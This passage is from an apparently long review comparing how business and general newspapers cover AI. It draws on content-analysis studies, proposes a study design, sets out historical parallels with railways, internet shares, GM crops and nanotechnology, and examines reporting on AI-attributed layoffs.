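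The finding about hype is probably the most dated because the sample predates ChatGPT. The articles almost never used the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence", whereas by 2026 reporters had to decide how to cover a prospectus that mentioned human extinction. Vicsek and colleagues think catastrophic predictions have become more prominent since ChatGPT, and suggest that future studies count these as a form of hype.

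Politics may also explain the difference. The Journal was the only business newspaper of the three and the only one on the political right. Vicsek and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, which found that left-leaning outlets were more critical of AI. Three newspapers are too few to show how much of the Journal's friendlier tone came from its readership and how much from its politics. Ownership doesn't seem to explain the Journal's tone, since the Post was the most critical paper even though it belongs to Amazon's founder.

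### Danish trade papers and national newspapers

*Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026) examines a later year and many more outlets. Three journalists did the study as fellows of the Constructive Institute in Aarhus, which promotes journalism that looks for nuance and solutions. They searched Danish print media and the websites of two public broadcasters for articles from 2025, read 1,189 of them and kept the 498 that clearly linked AI to a Danish company. They gave each article one main topic and judged whether its headline and subheading presented AI positively, neutrally or negatively.

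| | Trade media | National news media |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 54% | 38% |
| Neutral | 35% | 28% |
| Negative | 11% | 34% |
| Main topic is company strategy and market position | 39% | 23% |
| Main topic is regulation, responsibility or data security | 6% | 18% |

National media also devoted 21% of their articles to employees and working life. Trade media wrote more about how the technology works, the main topic of a quarter of their articles.

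Tone depended heavily on topic. Across all the outlets, 72% of articles about savings, productivity and financial results were positive, as were 60% of those about strategy. Articles about regulation and employees were more reserved or critical. As with Chuan and colleagues' American newspapers, the choice of topics alone would therefore make trade papers look more favourable than national ones. Vestergaard and colleagues give the tone for each topic and for each type of outlet, but not for each topic within each type of outlet, so their report doesn't show whether trade papers covered regulation more favourably than national newspapers did.

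The comparison is also between trade media and national newspapers, rather than between the financial press and the general press. Danish trade media include Ingeniøren, written for engineers, and Motormagasinet, written for the motor trade. Their readers are more likely to buy or use an AI system at work than to trade shares in the company that makes it. Børsen, the Danish business daily where Vestergaard works, counts as a national newspaper alongside the general daily Politiken, because the authors followed the database's classification. If Børsen is as favourable as the trade papers, including it makes the national group look more positive, and the table understates the gap between trade papers and general newspapers. The authors have released their full dataset, so anyone could separate Børsen's articles from the rest.

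Judging coverage by its headlines alone can exaggerate its tone. In *Frame Analysis of News Reports on AI*, Choi and Cho (2024) coded headlines and articles separately for 338 items from 11 South Korean general dailies. They judged 11% of headlines but only 7% of articles negative, and 4% of headlines but only 1.5% of articles positive. If the same is true of Danish headlines, they make the coverage look both more negative and more positive than the full articles would.

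In a first trial on ten articles, the three Danish coders all agreed on the tone of only a quarter of those they assessed for tone. They agreed more often after reducing the tone categories from five to three, but they retested on the same ten articles, which they had already discussed. They then divided the full set among themselves. They ran no statistical tests, although the 23-point gap in negative headlines is large enough that some careless coding would not erase it.

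The coders gave a negative score to the headline "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry", though a reader could take it as an argument for buying robots. The same is true of many of the 27 articles about companies that hadn't adopted AI or barely used it. The coders marked 78% of these as negative, which is about 21 of the study's 107 negative articles. One article in this group, headlined "Companies in Zealand are lagging behind on AI", reports bad news for the companies but assumes that they ought to have AI.

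Vestergaard and colleagues noticed this, and recommend that journalists report on when AI is the wrong tool for a job. The assumption that everyone must adopt AI also appears in general news. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied three general newspapers, The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil, between June 2020 and September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports their finding that the newspapers described AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. Magalhães argues that this serves the interests of large technology companies. A general newspaper can therefore help the industry even if it often criticises AI.

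The Danish study also suggests that business readers learn more about what companies plan to do with AI than about what it has earned them, though the earnings matter more to an investor. Articles on strategy made up 33% of the coverage, and articles on savings and financial results about 12%. Dansk Erhverv, a Danish business organisation, found that 73% of its members who use AI thought it had made them more efficient, but only 27% had seen it directly improve their revenue or earnings.

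Vestergaard and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources explains much of the favourable tone. They had the impression that most people quoted were executives, people in power and enthusiastic experts, but they didn't code the sources, so they can't check this against their data as Vicsek and colleagues could.

### Studies that pool the outlets

Several other researchers have included a business newspaper in their sample but reported results for all their outlets together. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) analysed 1,588 articles from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of four countries. The quality newspapers were The Wall Street Journal in the United States, The Guardian in Britain, the Süddeutsche Zeitung in Germany and the Tages-Anzeiger in Switzerland. The study didn't compare outlets, and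 if it had, differences between countries would have been hard to separate from differences between readerships.

Their work still matters here for two reasons. The first is that it shows who interpreted AI in these articles. Human coders found that journalists, speaking in their own voice, supplied 63% of the interpretations, while people from business supplied 13%, scientists 12% and politicians 3%. A study that counts only quoted sources can therefore miss much of an article's slant. The Times reporters who added their own criticism fit this pattern.

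The second reason is that software and human coders can classify the same articles differently, as Zai and colleagues found. In articles about progress and about economic consequences, human coders found mostly positive positions, while the software found more negative ones. The software also attributed a third of the voices to politicians, because it counted any named politician who was the subject of a sentence, whether or not the article gave that person's view. Someone who compared software coding of the Journal with human coding of a general newspaper could mistake a difference in method for a difference between the newspapers.

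Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, studied coverage of generative AI in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. The newspapers wrote most often about its effects on society and the economy, and they attributed responsibility for ethical problems and their solutions to society more often than to individuals. These main findings combine the two newspapers, so they don't show whether the Journal differed from the Times in whom it held responsible or which effects it emphasized.

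*Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Press* (Vergeer, 2020) has the widest range of newspapers, covering every one in the Netherlands from 2000 to 2018. Different types of newspaper focused on different AI topics, but positive and negative sentiment stayed balanced across the press as a whole. Vergeer singles out religious newspapers, which wrote less about AI.

#### East Asia

South Korea has several daily newspapers devoted to the economy, so it would suit a direct comparison of business and general outlets. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, collected 56,468 articles about generative AI that appeared on Naver, the country's largest news portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. The articles came from 115 outlets, and the researchers pooled business newspapers with the rest.

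They used a language model to group the articles' sentences into topics. The six largest topics included companies' responses to generative AI, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, changes in the stock market, and investing in shares. Together the six made up only about 12% of the sentences, so the coverage was more varied than these topics suggest. Readers' comments were mostly about gloomier subjects, such as losses on cryptocurrency, fake news and the regulation of games. If most of the sentences on shares came from business papers, the difference between journalists and readers may partly reflect a difference between financial journalists and a general audience, but the pooled figures don't show whether this is so.

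Choi and Cho's sample contains no economic dailies, so it is useful for studying the Korean general press between ChatGPT's release and the end of June 2023. More than half of the articles (53%) were mainly about AI's effect on the economy or industry. Almost all of these were neutral, with 2% negative and 2% positive. In contrast, 40% of the articles about society, culture and education were negative.

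The Korean figures therefore support the American and Danish finding that topic affects tone. Choi and Cho judged 91% of their articles neutral, whereas Vicsek and colleagues found only 17% of theirs to be dominated by neither benefits nor costs. Korean reporters may write more neutrally than American ones, but the coding rules also matter, because the researchers asked their coders different questions.

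In a master's thesis, *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*, Kung (2026) analysed 988 articles from Economic Daily News and three general outlets in Taiwan. The coverage was optimistic about technology and nationalistic overall, and it often linked generative AI to the country's competitiveness and industrial strength because Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips. This suggests that business and general coverage may also converge when a whole country's prosperity depends on one industry, because general newspapers then have a reason to follow that industry's fortunes too.

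Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how economic and general dailies cover AI in Japan or India. In the United States, Kessler, Ponniah and colleagues (2025), in *Thirteen Ways of Looking at an Algorithm*, plan to compare mainstream outlets with professional publications such as Variety and The Hollywood Reporter. They have collected 3,770 articles from the first year after ChatGPT's release. They expect periodicals aimed at business executives to focus more on ownership and productivity than on workers' rights, privacy and quality of life, but as of October 2025 they had not finished their analysis.

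### Isolating the effect of writing for investors

The American and Danish comparisons both found that coverage for business readers was more favourable and less concerned with regulation. This is probably not a coincidence, but the business outlets also differ from the general ones in politics, topics and probably sources, and neither study separates the effects of those differences from the effect of readership. The only Danish evidence about investors comes from a business newspaper that the study grouped with the general outlets.

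The best designs for studying slant, such as Goldman and colleagues' study of the Journal and the Times, compare how outlets cover the same companies at the same time. A similar study could compare outlets' coverage of AI.

1. The researchers would list several hundred AI events from sources other than newspapers, such as court rulings, regulators' decisions, product releases and incident reports. They would record who stood to lose from each event and whether any listed company was involved.

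2. They would choose pairs of newspapers with the same owner and different readers. Economic Daily News and United Daily News belong to one Taiwanese group, and The Economic Times and The Times of India to one Indian company. The Journal and the New York Post also share an owner, but the Post is a tabloid, so that pair would mix readership with style.

3. They would find every article that each newspaper published about each event within, say, a week, and remove the newspaper's name.

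4. Coders would read the full articles without knowing where they had appeared. They would record investor losses and harm to other people separately, because a single category for costs puts a failed product and a wrongful arrest together. They would also record the sources and whether each had a stake.

The researchers could then estimate a simple equation:

Y(e, o) = α(e) + γ(g) + β × B(o) + ε(e, o)

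Y is 1 if newspaper o's article about event e gives more weight to harm than to benefit, and 0 otherwise. α(e) accounts for how bad the event looks across all newspapers, and γ(g) for the habits of the group that owns the paper. B is 1 for a business newspaper and 0 for a general one, and ε covers everything else. β is the remaining difference between business and general newspapers with the same owner when they report the same event.

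Readership could still matter if β were zero, because newspapers also choose which events to cover. Suppose the list contains 50 events that hurt companies and 50 that hurt only bystanders. A general newspaper covers 30 of each, while a business newspaper covers 40 of the company events and 10 of the bystander events. Both emphasise harm in every article about bystanders and in half of their articles about companies. β would be zero because they treat every shared event identically, but 75% of the general newspaper's articles would emphasise harm, compared with 60% of the business newspaper's. The business newspaper would also leave out 40 of the 50 events that hurt only bystanders. To measure this difference in coverage, the researchers would need a second estimate in which Y is 1 if the newspaper covered the event at all and 0 if it didn't.

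Researchers comparing business and general news outlets shouldn't simply adjust for topics and sources and treat the remaining difference as the effect of serving investors. An editor who thinks about shareholders may send more reporters to earnings calls and fewer to a hearing on biased software. Those choices are part of how readership affects the news, and a statistical adjustment would remove them from the result.

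Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If harm dominated in 37% of general articles and 27% of business articles, researchers would need about 340 articles of each type for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level. Vicsek and colleagues had 208 articles in total. Only a quarter of those quoted invested sources alone, so researchers would need about four times as many articles to detect a gap of the same size within that group. Matching articles by event would reduce these numbers somewhat.

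The difference between business and general news outlets could also change over time, so the list of events should run from before ChatGPT to the present. In 2022 AI was mostly a product companies sold, and a newspaper for investors had good reason to report how it could increase sales. By early 2026 it was also lowering the share prices of software companies. Their shareholders needed to know what could go wrong, so business newspapers might now be more negative than general ones, though mainly about losses to shareholders.

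News agency stories would allow an easier test. Reuters sells the same story to trading desks and to general newspapers, whose editors often shorten it. A researcher could collect a few hundred Reuters stories about AI and record which paragraphs the general newspapers cut and which they moved up. If the newspapers regularly cut analysts' estimates and kept passages about victims, the difference would reflect editors' ideas of what their readers want, since the event, reporter and sources would be the same.

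## How business coverage treated earlier technologies

Studies of AI coverage describe an unfinished boom, but researchers who study older technologies can compare what newspapers wrote with what later happened to prices and people.

### Railways

In 1844 and 1845 British promoters launched more than 1,000 railway companies. An index of railway shares doubled between mid-1843 and the summer of 1845, crashed that autumn and ended the decade well below where it had started. Newspapers were most investors' only source of information, since no analysts followed the companies and few companies had to send accounts to their shareholders.

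The economist Robert Shiller has argued that newspapers spread speculative booms because they need to interest their readers. Campbell, Turner and Walker tested his claim on the Railway Mania in *The Role of the Media in a Bubble* (2012). The Mania makes a good test because the leading investors' weekly, the Railway Times, had an obvious motive for hype. Railway companies paid it an estimated £14,000 a week for advertisements, which took up 15% of its words in 1843 and 55% in 1845.

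The researchers collected the prices of 591 railway shares over 417 weeks and measured the tone of the press in two ways. Software calculated the share of positive words in each article. The researchers also read the articles from the four years around the peak and scored each column +1, 0 or −1, with separate scores for reports of past events and for forecasts. They then estimated an equation that looks like this in simplified form:

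R(t) = Σ [a(i) × R(t−i) + b(i) × N(t−i) + c(i) × P(t−i) + d(i) × F(t−i)]

R is the return on railway shares in week t, and N is the return on the shares of 22 other large companies. P measures how positive the paper's reports of past events were, and F measures how positive its forecasts were. The sum runs over the previous four weeks. If the paper's optimism pushed prices up, the d terms should be positive.

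For the Railway Times, the estimates were slightly negative and statistically insignificant. The c terms gave some evidence that shares rose after favourable reports of past events, as would happen if readers were learning facts from them. When the researchers reversed the equation to predict tone from returns, they found that the newspaper's articles became more positive after the market rose and less positive after it fell.

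Other papers warned readers while prices were still climbing. An investor could buy a railway share with a small deposit and pay the rest when the company called for it. The Economist predicted in April 1845 that many holders would be unable to pay. On 1 July The Times asked "whence is to come all the money" for the planned lines, and it remained hostile. After the crash, the Railway Times blamed The Times for causing it in nine consecutive weekly leading articles.

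Campbell and colleagues tested the accusation with an event study. In the week after a railway editorial in The Times or The Economist, railway shares rose by an average of 0.38% and outperformed the shares of other large companies.

That average mixes the warnings with editorials on routine matters, such as the government's railway department, and a reader who took The Times seriously in July might not have sold until October. The timing is stronger evidence, because prices kept rising through the summer after both papers had published their warnings, and the October editorials mostly repeated them. Campbell and colleagues attribute the crash to a poor harvest and to the many new schemes that would compete with existing lines. The railways' dividends did eventually fall, from 7% in 1847 to 3% by 1850.

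If the press fed the boom, it probably did so through its adverts. Each was a short prospectus giving the proposed route, a list of local gentry and businessmen who supported it, the expected benefits and a form for buying shares. The researchers left adverts out of their measure of tone, partly because their software scores a list of noblemen as neutral. That excluded more than half of what the Railway Times printed in the peak year, and the researchers accept that the adverts may have made the rush of new companies easier.

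The study also can't show how the papers treated harm to people who owned no shares, because the researchers scored only matters that affected shareholders. They give the example of a cut in fares, which is good news for passengers but perhaps not for investors. Coverage of railway accidents and the treatment of railway workers would need a separate study.

### Internet shares

For *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble* (2009), Bhattacharya, Galpin and colleagues read all the news published between 1996 and 2000 about 458 internet companies that had gone public and 458 comparable companies from other industries. They classified each of the 171,488 items as good, neutral or bad news. Coverage of the internet companies was more positive than coverage of the others while internet shares soared during the dot-com boom, and more negative once they fell.

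Between the start of 1997 and the market's peak on 24 March 2000, returns on the two groups of shares differed by 1,646%. News coverage explains 2.9% of that gap, or about 48 percentage points. That would be a large effect on an ordinary share over three years, but it leaves almost all of the boom unexplained. Campbell and colleagues cite more recent research finding that coverage can change how investors trade, which is compatible with a small effect of this size.

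The study included only items about one of the 916 companies, so it would have missed an article about how the internet would transform shopping if the article named none of them. Such articles could have persuaded people to buy internet shares in general. The same gap would matter in a study of AI, because reporters wrote a great deal about Anthropic's technology before the public could first buy its shares in November 2026.

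### Genetically modified crops

Unlike those two studies, research on biotechnology separates business reporters from their colleagues. In *Biotechnology and the American Media*, Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002) found that coverage in The New York Times and Newsweek between 1970 and 1999 was favourable at first. Both wrote mainly about scientific progress and economic prospects until the debate over cloning complicated their coverage. The earlier studies that Marks et al. (2007) reviewed suggest that medical biotechnology received more favourable coverage than farm biotechnology, which newspapers treated well at first and more harshly in the late 1990s.

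Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, coded 767 articles about genetically modified crops published in The New York Times and The Washington Post between 1978 and 2004. They scored each article on nine frames, giving 0 if the frame was absent, 1 if it was present and 2 if it led the story. They also identified what kind of journalist wrote each article where they could.

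| Average score (0 to 2) | Business reporters (202 articles) | Science writers (112) | Political and general reporters (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets and competitiveness | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Rules and regulation | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.21 |
| Scientific uncertainty | 0.82 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| New research | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Ethics | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

At the same two newspapers, business reporters scored more than twice as high as science writers on the markets frame and more than a third lower on uncertainty, the frame that includes risks to health and the environment. Because both groups had the same owners and readers, this is the clearest evidence from any earlier technology that business reporters cover a subject differently.

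The gap doesn't seem to come from changing times, although science writers did much of their work on the subject in the 1980s. The uncertainty frame was strongest in 1980–87 and 2000–02, and by Nisbet and Huge's figures each group published about 53% of its articles in those two periods. A likelier explanation is that the two groups covered different kinds of event, since a merger gives a reporter less reason to discuss allergies than a new study does. The uncertainty frame also isn't a pure measure of criticism, because it includes articles in which someone dismisses the opponents' science as unsound.

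Business, science and political reporters largely ignored ethics. Foreign correspondents gave it more attention, scoring 0.61, and guest writers on the opinion pages scored 0.88. More surprisingly, business reporters scored only 0.20 on patents, even though ownership of seeds was central to the industry's profits. A topic's importance to investors therefore did not guarantee coverage.

Over the 25 years, coverage shifted from science writers to business reporters. Science writers' share of the articles fell from 38% in 1980–87 to 4% in 2003–04, while business reporters' share rose from 14% to 40%.

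In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that StarLink, a genetically modified corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed, had got into human food. He sent Taco Bell taco shells to a laboratory, which found StarLink in them. He then searched a newspaper database for a sympathetic reporter and chose Marc Kaufman of The Washington Post, who had covered science and health at his previous paper. Kaufman's story ran on page two on 18 September. Kraft recalled the shells nationwide four days later. The New York Times covered the affair only after the recall, on the front of its business section.

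The Times story opened with a quotation from one of Bohlen's allies, who called the affair a "very poignant cautionary tale" about regulation, so the business section did not shut out critics. But the recall made the story business news because it cost a company money. Aventis, which had developed StarLink, fired three executives of its crop division and put the division up for sale. Reports emerged that December that the Environmental Protection Agency had known of the contamination as early as 1997, but most editors still left the subject to business and science reporters.

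Nisbet and Huge think modified food caused so little controversy in the United States partly because political reporters wrote relatively little about it. Newspapers have more political reporters than science writers and give them more space, so a subject gets more coverage when political reporters take it up. Political and general reporters wrote 12% of the articles on modified crops in 2000–02, compared with 25% of the coverage of stem cell research in 2001, when that research was the subject of a major national debate.

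The causation could run the other way, because editors send political reporters to a subject once politicians are fighting over it, and Congress paid little attention to crops. Bohlen's discovery also had to compete for coverage with a disputed presidential election. Coverage soon settled at a modest level. *Choices* (2005), a magazine about farm and food policy, counted 210 articles on agricultural biotechnology in 2001 and 173 in 2002 across the Times, the Post and The Wall Street Journal, an average of about five a month per paper.

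### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a metre across, reached American newspapers mainly as a business story. Andrew Laing of Cormex Research surveyed 2004 coverage of it in twelve American publications, including The Wall Street Journal. He found that 52% ran in the business pages and 15% in the health and science sections, according to the Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News*.

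About 71% of the American items mentioned a benefit and 24% mentioned a risk. Investment risk was mentioned most often, in 35% of cases. If that is a share of the items that mentioned any risk, about 8% of all the coverage warned readers that they might lose money. The 24% figure therefore includes warnings about investments, not just hazards such as toxic particles.

Sharon Friedman of Lehigh University and Brenda Egolf found only 71 articles about nanotechnology's dangers to health and the environment in American newspapers and newswires between 2000 and 2004, and 50 in British ones. Close to half of the headlines were negative, although the articles were balanced overall. Choi and Cho later found a similar pattern in Korean coverage of AI, where headlines were more negative than the stories. Friedman warned that a single finding of harm from particles in sunscreen or cosmetics could end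 the public's calm.

American stories about nanotechnology risk rose from 36 in 2005 to 57 in 2006, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology Regulators Make News*. But nothing like StarLink followed. *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks* gives an average of 36.7 risk articles a year for both countries combined between 2000 and 2009. Ten events drew modest attention in that decade, and coverage of regulation grew slowly.

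### Climate change

Climate change is a harm rather than a technology, but newspapers for investors have covered it for decades. Lauren Feldman, P. Sol Hart and Tijana Milosevic compared 642 news articles from 2006 to 2011 in The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Washington Post and USA Today. Rutgers University, where Feldman taught, reports that the Journal discussed the impacts of climate change about half as often as the other three papers.

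The Journal discussed actions people might take to limit climate change in 93% of its articles, compared with 81% to 84% in the other papers, and it tended to present those actions as a conflict, for instance between environmentalists and business. All four papers usually covered the threat and the possible remedies in separate stories, so few of their readers saw the measures alongside a reason for them.

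Feldman attributes the difference to the Journal's conservative editorial stance, but its readership could produce the same pattern. Investors may have more reason to follow a carbon tax, which costs power companies money as soon as it starts, than a flood in a distant country, which may never affect their shares. Shen's finding that only political news about AI reliably affected returns fits this second explanation. Feldman's study can't separate the two explanations because it included neither a conservative newspaper for general readers nor a business newspaper with different politics. The comparison of AI coverage in the Journal, the Times and the Post had the same weakness.

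The Journal's attention to climate measures also shows that business readers don't always get less news about regulation. Danish trade papers wrote less about AI rules than national newspapers did, and the Post wrote more about them than the Journal did in 2021–22. But on genetically modified crops, business reporters gave regulation almost as much attention as science writers did. One possible reason is that crop and climate rules already threatened particular companies, while most AI rules were still proposals.

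### Booms, accidents and arguments

The railway and internet studies both found that coverage grew more cheerful as prices rose. Coverage of genetically modified crops only partly fit that pattern. Between 1995 and 1997 the share price of Monsanto, the leading company, rose from $10 to nearly $60. The market frame reached its highest level in those years and the uncertainty frame its lowest. Yet the Times and the Post together published only 33 articles on the subject over the same period, so the boom changed what journalists stressed but did not lead them to write more.

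AI is closer to the railways in this respect, because coverage has surged along with investment. Coverage of railway shares declined soon after the market peaked. The Railway Times also lost about three-quarters of its circulation between 1845 and 1850, while The Economist's grew by a third. Readers may have been punishing the Railway Times for its optimism, or they may have lost interest in railways, since its two main rivals shrank as well. If AI shares crashed and business editors reassigned their AI reporters, fewer journalists would be left to notice harm to bystanders.

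Newspaper coverage of genetically modified crops emphasized uncertainty early, rather than starting with economic promise and turning to danger after an accident. The uncertainty frame was strongest in 1980–87, years before the first modified foods went on sale, when activists were suing to stop field trials and federal agencies were disputing who should regulate them. In 1986 the Reagan administration divided the job among existing agencies, without new rules. Coverage then fell below 20 articles a year for most of the 1990s.

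Public arguments seem to bring risk into the news more than accidents do. In *The framing of nanotechnologies in the British newspaper press*, Anderson, Allan and colleagues trace much of the coverage in the fifteen months after April 2003 to a single intervention by Prince Charles that month, and no accident had set it off. The contamination of food with StarLink, a genetically modified corn, hurt companies badly, but Nisbet and Huge report that it barely changed American regulation or public concern.

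### When the makers give the warning

In all these cases, the companies mostly promoted the benefits of their technologies, while other people raised the fears. Railway promoters advertised the advantages of their lines while The Times asked where the money would come from. Monsanto ran a global publicity campaign for modified crops in the mid-1990s. When researchers reported in 2001 that modified genes had spread to native maize in Mexico, an industry campaign attacked them and their science. A business reporter who relied on companies for information would have heard little about danger, which may partly explain why business reporters scored so low on uncertainty.

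AI companies supply both the promotion and the warnings. A railway advert listed a scheme's supporters, whereas Anthropic's prospectus repeats the concern that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Bohlen had to find a laboratory and then a sympathetic journalist, but the reporters who wrote about extinction in October 2026 did so while covering a share offering, an ordinary part of their job.

Biotechnology is the nearest precedent. In 1975 scientists working on recombinant DNA, the basis of genetic engineering, met at Asilomar in California and asked the National Institutes of Health to oversee their experiments, partly because they feared that Congress would pass a law. Nisbet and Huge see this as the start of a period in which scientists, agencies and companies settled the rules among themselves, with little press attention and little say for anyone else.

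The resemblance to AI is limited. The scientists at Asilomar were not selling shares, and American companies could not be sure of patenting modified organisms until a Supreme Court ruling in 1980. The scientists' request led to a quiet system of peer review, while AI companies' warnings make headlines and some of their executives have asked for legislation. But in both cases the people who raised the alarm had a strong interest in what the remedy would be.

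Warnings from AI makers also complicate the usual way of measuring slant. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles quoting only people with a stake in an AI product were the most favourable, and a researcher could reasonably have treated such sources as a sign of reassuring coverage. That method would misclassify an article that quotes only Amodei on the chance of disaster, so a study of recent coverage would have to record what the invested source said as well as who it was.

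Business reporters who get their warnings from a technology's makers will hear mostly about the dangers those makers choose to mention. Anthropic describes models that break into computer systems or could help someone build a weapon. Allmendinger and colleagues found that listed companies rarely warn investors about harms such as damage to the supply of news. Reporters still depend on outsiders to learn about those harms, such as Bohlen, who tests the product himself and then looks for someone willing to print the result.

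## Coverage of AI and jobs

Companies announce job cuts themselves, often alongside their quarterly results, so reporters don't need someone like Bohlen to tell them about the cuts. In these announcements, employers increasingly give AI as the reason. Before ChatGPT, newspaper stories about AI were rarely about job losses, but by 2026 job losses were in the news every month.

### One layoff, three stories

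Suppose an insurer replaces 1,000 claims handlers, who each cost $80,000 a year, with an AI system. The insurer saves $80 million a year, less the price of the system. A software company that charged it $2,000 a year for each handler's account loses $2 million a year in sales. Until the handlers find other work, they might spend $30 million a year less in shops and restaurants. A business reporter could accurately describe the layoff as a saving that lifts the insurer's margins, a threat to the software company, or a fall in demand that hurts companies in general.

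Savings from AI were a common story in 2025. On 7 November, Axios (2025), citing Goldman Sachs, told readers of its markets newsletter that companies were adopting AI faster than expected and that this was raising productivity rather than causing layoffs. Executives were also talking openly about needing fewer people. Clifford (2025), in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*, quotes her Fortune colleague Geoff Colvin, who wrote that among the heads of America's largest companies "having fewer employees is becoming a badge of honor".

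By February 2026 the threat AI posed to employers was moving markets. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported on 13 February that investors had driven down the shares of companies they saw as likely losers from AI. Shares in AppLovin, a software company, fell 19.7% in a day even though its profit had beaten forecasts. Strategists at the bank UBS expected more defaults among companies with low credit ratings. The article focuses on the risk to shareholders and lenders, and workers appear only near the end, in statistics. Fewer people had filed for unemployment benefits than the week before, and Choe explained that a stronger job market could lead the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates where they were, so good news for workers can disappoint investors.

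The fall in demand is the one version that investors can't avoid by picking different shares. Each company keeps all the money it saves by cutting jobs, but the lost spending is spread over everyone else, so cuts that make sense for each company could hurt them all. An essay by Citrini Research made this story famous in early 2026 with a hypothetical scenario in which such a spiral led to a crisis in 2028. The story depends on nobody else spending the money that employers save. If the insurer cuts its prices, its customers have more to spend elsewhere, and if it pays larger dividends, its shareholders have more to spend.

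These articles are examples, and only a content analysis could show how far the balance of coverage moved across the press. One plausible reason for a shift is that once investors were selling shares in software companies, reporters had to explain which employers might lose customers to AI, as well as which might save on wages.

On 3 November 2026 the Chinese investor site 金融界 reported in *AI浪潮推动企业裁员* (2026) that shares in PayPal and Microsoft had risen slightly after the companies announced job cuts, while shares in Volvo Cars, which had blamed collapsing demand in Asia, had fallen sharply. Chris Armstrong, a strategist at the bank Berenberg, said the reaction depended largely on whether investors thought a company was adjusting from a position of strength or because it had no choice. The article covers the loss of thousands of jobs entirely in terms of its effect on share prices.

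### Forecasts from the people who sell the technology

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A warning like this is easy to report because it has a famous source and a large number, and the forecast can't be checked at the time.

Amodei's warning about job losses was better advertising than a warning of extinction, because employers might pay for a model that can do an office worker's job. He may have been sincere, but reporters had more reason to mention his financial interest here than when he talked about catastrophe.

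Hoffman (2026) writes in *AI and Jobs* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both acknowledged being wrong about AI's effect on jobs, and that Amodei now expects automation to widen people's responsibilities. US unemployment was 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). That rate shows no sign of Amodei's forecast coming true, but it doesn't refute the forecast, which runs to 2030.

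Other executives make news about jobs when they talk to investors. Goldman Sachs' *There are growing signs of weakness in the US job market* found that about half of the discussions of layoffs in the technology industry mentioned AI in two recent reporting quarters. It also found that managers usually mentioned AI in connection with their workforce several times before they began to discuss layoffs, which could give an attentive reporter some warning.

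### The monthly count

Many stories about AI layoffs rely on one source, the monthly report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work. The report gives the number of job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counted 75,321 announced cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October.

Employers attributed 20,992 job cuts to AI in November 2026, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍* (2026), published by the Chinese finance site 中财网. In the first eleven months of the year, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 21% of the total. They attributed 54,694 cuts to AI in the same months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas's *Challenger Report* (2025).

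A few large plans can greatly change the monthly count of job cuts, and some take years to carry out, so a 16-fold rise doesn't mean AI became 16 times better at replacing people in a month. 中财网 mentions that Procter & Gamble intends to use automation to cut the staff who make and deliver its products by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced more cuts than any other industry in November, so the month's total may include many jobs that will disappear gradually.

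The same report can support opposite headlines. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a story from the political newspaper The Hill, reported further down that announced cuts for the year to date were 41% lower than in 2025. AI's share of the cuts has grown partly because employers are announcing fewer cuts for other reasons. Announced cuts are also a small part of all job losses, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics usually counts well over a million layoffs and dismissals a month.

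### Was AI the reason?

Challenger's figures record the reasons employers give for job cuts, and "because of AI" can mean several things. AI may now do the work. The company may be cutting staff to pay for AI, in which case AI has not replaced them. Or the company may be blaming AI for cuts caused by falling sales because that sounds better.

Researchers have found some evidence for the last two. Goldman Sachs analysts, whom Clifford quotes, compared companies that had recently announced layoffs with others in the same industries. Investment, debt and interest costs had grown faster at the companies with layoffs, and profit had grown more slowly. Many of these companies had blamed restructuring or automation, but the analysts suspected they needed the money. Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes businesses, writes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026)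 that some companies laid people off before investing in AI, to free up cash.

His main figure comes from an Atlanta Federal Reserve study, in which about 90% of executives thought AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. If they are right, few employers can already be doing the same work with fewer people. The remaining 10% could include many of the companies making the cuts, so the figure is a reason to doubt the explanation but doesn't disprove it.

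Others also doubt that AI is behind all the layoffs attributed to it. CFO Brew's *'AI-related' layoffs may not be all they appear*, written for finance chiefs, quotes Peter Cappelli, a management professor, who called some of the announcements spin and "the kind of thing investors want to hear". Altman has said that executives often use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. The payments company Klarna had boasted that AI could replace its staff, but it resumed hiring in May 2025 after a freeze. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast suggest judging such claims by whether the employer's plan names the work that AI will change.

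Nearly all of this scepticism appeared in business outlets. It fits the pattern in The Wall Street Journal, which was favourable to AI but wary of hype. A company that presents job cuts caused by weak sales as an AI strategy misleads its shareholders, so reporters who write for shareholders have reason to expose it. They have less reason to find out what happened to the workers who left.

### What share prices did

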